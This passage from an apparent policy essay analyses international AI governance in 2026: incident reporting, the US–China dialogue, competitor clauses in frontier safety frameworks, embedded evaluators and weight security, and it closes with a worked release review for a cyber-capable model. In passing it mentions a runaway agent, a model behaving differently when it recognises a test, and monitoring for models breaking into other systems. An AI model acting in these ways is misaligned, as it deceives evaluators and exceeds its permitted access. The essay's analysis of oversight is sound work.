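OpenAI is the obvious party to answer to Australia, since it built the agent and is best placed to know what the agent did. But a foreign government can't easily make an American company hand over its records, and may need help from the US government, which has its own reasons to keep a leading developer's methods secret.

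It is harder to say whether the US government should also be held responsible. States are normally responsible for their own officials and for people acting on their instructions, and an agent that no government directed is neither. But the Commerce Department showed in the same month that it could make a developer switch off two models within a day. Other countries can fairly expect a government with that much power over its companies to make them report such incidents, even if the government didn't cause them.

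The timing of the report also matters because, until the company tells the affected government, officials there can't close the gap, work out what has leaked or rule out a hostile state's involvement. The company may have good reasons to finish its own investigation first, but by waiting it makes a foreign-policy decision on behalf of two governments. A duty to send a short warning immediately and the details later would be a small burden on the company.

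### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have started to set up a way to handle incidents of this kind, though only between themselves. They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they announced a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November".

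According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is the right aim because the problem comes largely from guesswork.

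A week later, it was still unclear from the public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington can't warn Beijing about a runaway agent until the company reports it to the US government. Beijing would also have to judge whether the warning was honest, because a state that had been caught spying might well blame a faulty agent.

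Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

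An unwritten promise that nobody can check is close to what Patell and Guest mean by "cheap talk." They still think regular talks have some value, because each side can notice when the other's fears are growing, and the two can use the talks to negotiate stronger commitments. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. It would be useful for the two sides to work through some scenarios together in the dialogue, and neither would have to reveal a model to do it.

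It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no public account of the meeting or of a postponement has emerged. The report also said that the original agreement was for a meeting in the fourth quarter, which would leave time until the end of December. The leaders' talks in Shenzhen apparently weren't the promised exchange, since five days after them the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due in November.

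Caixin's description accompanied a column by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, which proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would help with most of the models that people worry about today. But if they applied only once a company was preparing to release a model, they wouldn't cover models it never meant to release.

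## How developers' safety practice takes rivals into account

Until governments agree on rules for releases, developers mostly follow their own. The frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on capability tests, safeguards against misuse, monitoring and security for model weights.

The tests are meant to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers may also retrain the model, as an attacker could. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A model that can automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity, and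 OpenAI can then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

Safeguards and monitoring make a hosted model harder to misuse, and weight security stops a thief from getting a copy without those protections. But these measures don't help a developer judge whether holding a model back will do any good if a rival releases a similar one next month. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews releases, weighs the model's capability, the ways it could cause severe harm, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. Only the last of these concerns rivals, and it covers only models they have already deployed. The list doesn't include how a foreign government is likely to respond.

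### What the competitor clauses allow

All three frameworks let the developer take less careful rivals into account. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on the risk rivals' models pose anyway | Another frontier developer has built or released a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Another public model is about as capable and has weaker safeguards or security |
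| Permitted change | Continue development or deployment despite the high overall risk | Require weaker safeguards in that area of capability | Judge that its own release adds little risk, or accept less security for the weights |
| Limits | Must admit when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms | No meaningful increase in overall risk; safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | The remaining risk must be acceptable |
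| Disclosure | How it compares with rivals, how that affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to promote regulation | A public acknowledgement, with information showing that OpenAI is still the more careful | None under the clause itself |
| Approval | The board and an oversight trust, if the comparison plays a major role | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

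In June 2026 OpenAI said that its framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but the company may have revised the framework's clause on rival developers since then.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest on paper because, read literally, it lets the company weaken only a safeguard that has almost stopped making a difference. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still attracted criticism when it appeared. Google DeepMind's clause is the easiest to use, since the company doesn't have to disclose that its reviewers relied on it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

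Anthropic's clause affects a bigger decision, because it concerns whether to go ahead at all. Anthropic has also made commitments that become stricter depending on what rivals do:

- If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
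- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A model that was only excellent at hacking wouldn't trigger either commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

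The commitments also require evidence that Anthropic may not be able to get. If rivals keep their best models for internal use, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that none of them is close. OpenAI's clause has a similar problem, because outsiders can test Claude's safeguards but can't inspect Anthropic's monitoring.

Open-weight models are much easier to check, since anyone can download and test them, so the models that a developer can most easily cite are often Chinese. None of the three clauses treats foreign rivals differently from domestic ones. Under DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, a strong American open-weight release could likewise make it easier for DeepSeek to publish its next model. A careless release in either country can therefore loosen the rules that developers follow in the other.

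### The argument for conditional promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the precautions it required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever those precautions weren't ready. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons.

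Anthropic argues in the new policy that total risk depends on every developer. If one company stops while others continue with weaker precautions, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence policy. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself. It acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy.

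The argument fits the race models fairly well. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is too careful loses. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a company's promise to slow down if the other firm does could help both, but only if it is believable.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone who had pushed for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. It also accepts that people had reason to think Anthropic had bound itself, and that this was Anthropic's fault. A commenter on its LessWrong version objected that the old text was clearly unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change.

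In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't keep. This loss of trust matters even if the new policy is wiser, because a conditional promise is supposed to encourage others to reciprocate, and they may hesitate if the company has already withdrawn a firmer one.

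A deeper objection is that every developer can cite the others. Suppose that five public models could all help with the same attack. An attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of four careful developers' models and a 60% chance with the fifth. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 74%.

Suppose one careful developer cites the careless one as a reason to relax its safeguards, which raises the attacker's chance of beating them to 40%. The attacker's overall chance rises to 83%. If the other three careful developers follow one at a time, it rises to 88%, 92% and finally 95%. The first relaxation adds about nine percentage points and the last fewer than three, so each developer can argue more plausibly than the one before that its own change adds little risk. Together the four changes add 21 points, although all four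 developers are still more protective than the careless one, as OpenAI's clause requires.

OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, might block the first relaxation but allow the fourth. In reality the attempts aren't independent, because a technique that beats one model often works on others, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. They still show that careful developers' safeguards can protect people when a careless model is available, which makes "a rival has already released something worse" a weaker excuse than it sounds.

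On balance, conditional promises are defensible if someone other than the developer checks whether the condition holds. OpenAI comes closest to this by promising to share information that would validate its claim. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, when a comparison with rivals plays a major role. Both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance, and neither can inspect a competitor.

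### Attempts to slow down together

Several proposals in 2026 tried to avoid this trap by getting developers to coordinate. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" took up the idea in July, though it cannot hold developers to a slower pace.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that independent evaluators work inside the developers, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries then cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

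Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Evaluators often used to receive a finished model shortly before its launch, which is too late to catch problems that arise during internal use, including those behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Testing at that stage also doesn't show how well the company monitors its models or responds to bad behaviour. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

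Anthropic acted within five weeks. Its post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged communications with lawyers. Anthropic also generally withholds the models' architecture, because METR may also work for other companies.

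METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only material that falls into narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts went too far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator with these terms so far, and that evaluators at the lowest of three levels, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

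Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still expand access.

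These agreements could help with checking conditions, because METR now works with both companies. But its team at Anthropic can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, so any comparison would have to rely mainly on published reports. The right to publish also doesn't include the right to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo has a stake in this work, but its warning applies to its own contract as much as to METR's.

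The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers more developers but asks less of each. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
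- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings

The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord adds no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

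On 3 December, the companies agreed on deadlines. Besides hiring auditors, they are to form their internal teams by the end of the year. According to CNA, they will "aim to" have the board committees review compliance by 31 January. The main visible progress so far is therefore the evaluators already working at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic had promised its evaluators before the accord.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops or releases models. The accord also covers no Chinese developer, so it can't reassure an American company that would slow down only if DeepSeek did. Such reassurance would take the international cooperation in Amodei's third step, and the dialogue between Washington and Beijing has produced no published limit on pace.

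### Why weight security is a shared problem

If several companies have similar models, someone who wants to steal the weights needs to rob only the one with the weakest security.

Google DeepMind bases its security levels on RAND's five-level scale. Its "Security Level 2+" combines RAND's second level with extra precautions against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind recommends it for models that could contribute to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for one that can fully automate a research team's work.

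Google DeepMind recommends a surprisingly low level of security for cyber models. It accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but thinks that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm, so higher security wouldn't justify the harm to innovation. This argument is reasonable for the world as a whole, where defenders may eventually adapt, but less convincing for a country whose hospitals haven't adapted yet. Google DeepMind adds that its actual security may often exceed these recommendations.

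Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry meet a higher target, roughly RAND's fourth security level, once a model can replace the scarce experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. But it doesn't promise to meet that target alone. In May 2025, it also excluded sophisticated insiders, including employees working for a foreign state, from the threats that its existing security standard had to stop.

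Both companies treat security as partly a collective problem. Google DeepMind says that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier field applies them. That is true when several developers have equivalent models, but much less so when one developer is clearly ahead. Its model may be the only one with those capabilities, so securing the weights protects the lead even if every rival is careless. A developer should therefore not use its rivals' poor security as an excuse for neglecting its own while it is ahead, since that is when its security matters most.

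Anthropic thinks the required security should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Developers or states within such a regime wouldn't have to guard their model weights against each other. This would save money if the United States and China ever agreed on common rules. The approach seems optimistic, though, because a government could obey every safety rule and still want to steal a rival's model for its armed forces.

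### Testing by more than one government

A foreign government has little reason to take the US government's word that an American model is safe. Its own institute can test the model, look for dangers that matter locally, and warn its banks or hospitals before launch. Testing by a foreign institute also helps if US intelligence services would rather keep some flaws secret. The institute can do most of this work through hosted access, which avoids creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

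The joint tests of Kimi K3 in July showed that AISI and CAISI can work together. Their agreement is useful evidence for both governments, although Chinese officials would probably find it more convincing if a Chinese institute had taken part.

It is still unclear whether the US review under Executive Order 14409 limits what developers may share with foreign institutes, because the framework is unpublished. Washington's brief restriction on AISI in the autumn suggests that any limits depend more on what officials currently want than on a settled rule. The review restricts access even for a developer's own staff, so a foreign institute might have to wait up to 30 days even if no rule excludes it.

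Export law is a firmer limit. Another order like the June directive could cut off foreign evaluators as well as AISI, and could even affect written findings. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its public Risk Reports to comply with export controls and national-security restrictions. External reviewers receive fuller versions, but Anthropic can still remove anything it cannot legally share, so a foreign reviewer might see less than an American one.

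Developers can't remove this uncertainty on their own, but they can ask for permission early and publish which institutes tested a model and for how long. That would at least let a foreign government distinguish a model its institute had cleared from one it had never seen.

### A release review, step by step

Suppose an American developer has finished a model, X, that can find and exploit serious software flaws without help. X is slightly better at this than a competitor's hosted model and about six months ahead of the best open-weight model. All three have reached OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity but not "Critical", which would require safeguards during development too.

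The capability tests show that X needs strong safeguards. The developer then hires outside testers to attack those safeguards, and the testers find a few narrow ways past them but no universal jailbreak. The security protecting X's weights meets Google DeepMind's level 2+, which probably wouldn't stop the best state intelligence services. If the US government decides that X is a covered model, the review can add up to 30 days.

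The developer next considers whether its rivals' models justify relaxing X's safeguards. The competitor's hosted model doesn't, because it has comparable safeguards. The open-weight model might, because users can remove its safeguards and OpenAI's trigger depends on the capability level a rival has reached, not on whether the rival matches X. But X can do things the open model can't, so weakening X's safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk, which OpenAI's clause doesn't allow. The developer therefore keeps the safeguards and still has to decide how to release X.

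In the table, M marks entries based on a published measurement or documented case, and J marks judgements. Unmarked entries follow from the form of release.

| | Internal use only | Selected defenders | Public hosted access, with cyber blocks | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state's wait for a substitute | About 6 months (J, based on a measured lag of 4–7 months) | About 6 months (J, same basis) | 4 to 6 months, since rivals can try distillation (J) | None |
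| Defenders reached | No outside users, but staff can scan others' code, as Anthropic did for over 1,000 projects (M) | About 200 organisations in two months, as in Glasswing (M) | Many thousands (J), though blocks can hinder real defensive work (M) | Anyone with the staff and hardware; number unknown (J) |
| Countries excluded | All, including allies | Most; Glasswing's expansion reached more than 15 (M) | China and other unsupported countries, except through resellers (M) | None |
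| Military uses | None abroad; the home government may ask for access (J) | Defensive use by the home state and some allies (J) | Some hidden use by foreign forces; the known cases are a provider's suspicions (J) | Any armed forces can adapt it unobserved (J) |
| Likely state response | Little unless news leaks, then suspicion (J) | Rivals call for their own version, as after Mythos (M, one case); allies ask to join | The home government may intervene, as with Fable 5 (M, one case) | Rivals adopt it; importing countries welcome it (J) |
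| Can the developer undo it? | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | Yes, if partners hold no copies | Yes, as the June shutdown showed (M), but distilled models remain | No |

The M entries vary in strength. AISI measured the lag on 70 tasks, whereas the entries on state responses are each based on one case. The waits start from the measured lag but are judgements, because the lag isn't the same as the time a particular state has to wait.

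Publishing the weights is the easiest option to reject for now, because it can't be undone. If open models catch up in about six months, waiting delays users by half a year, and the developer can still publish later. Supporters of openness could answer that defenders need a model they can run themselves, as Hugging Face did in July. The developer can meet much of that need by giving verified defenders a hosted version with fewer blocks, but this doesn't help defenders who can't send their data abroad.

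Keeping model X internal is hard to justify, because its safeguards have held up well in testing. The developer's staff could use X to find and report flaws in other people's software, but they couldn't scan private code without its owners' help. Withholding X wouldn't delay rivals in getting a substitute, and fewer defenders would be ready when they did.

The choice between limiting access to selected defenders and offering public hosted access is closer. Public access helps far more defenders, but if the safeguards fail, criminals get the capability months earlier. A limited release also doesn't guarantee defenders a useful head start. With a three-month window and an adversary that needs six months on average, defenders have only about a 38% chance of finishing in time by Commey's formula.

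A sensible decision would be to give selected defenders access for three months, pay for repairs to open-source software, and then open X to the public with its cyber blocks in place. The first group should include allied organisations and test institutes as well as American ones, if the US government allows it. Including allies adds little risk of transfer because they would use X on the developer's servers, and it avoids giving them another reason to turn to other suppliers. The developer should end the restricted period early if an equally capable public model appears, and extend it if testers find a universal jailbreak.

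This decision depends on some debatable judgements, so two reviewers could agree on every measured entry and still recommend different releases. One who thought that excluding China would make it invest much more might prefer immediate public access, even though China would still be on the excluded list. Another who doubted the safeguards would keep X restricted for longer, whatever China did.

The developer can improve the weakest entries by writing down predictions before launch. It might estimate, for example, a 60% chance that a Chinese security company announces a similar tool within three months, and a 30% chance that an allied government formally complains about being excluded. After three months, it could check both predictions and use the results in its next review.
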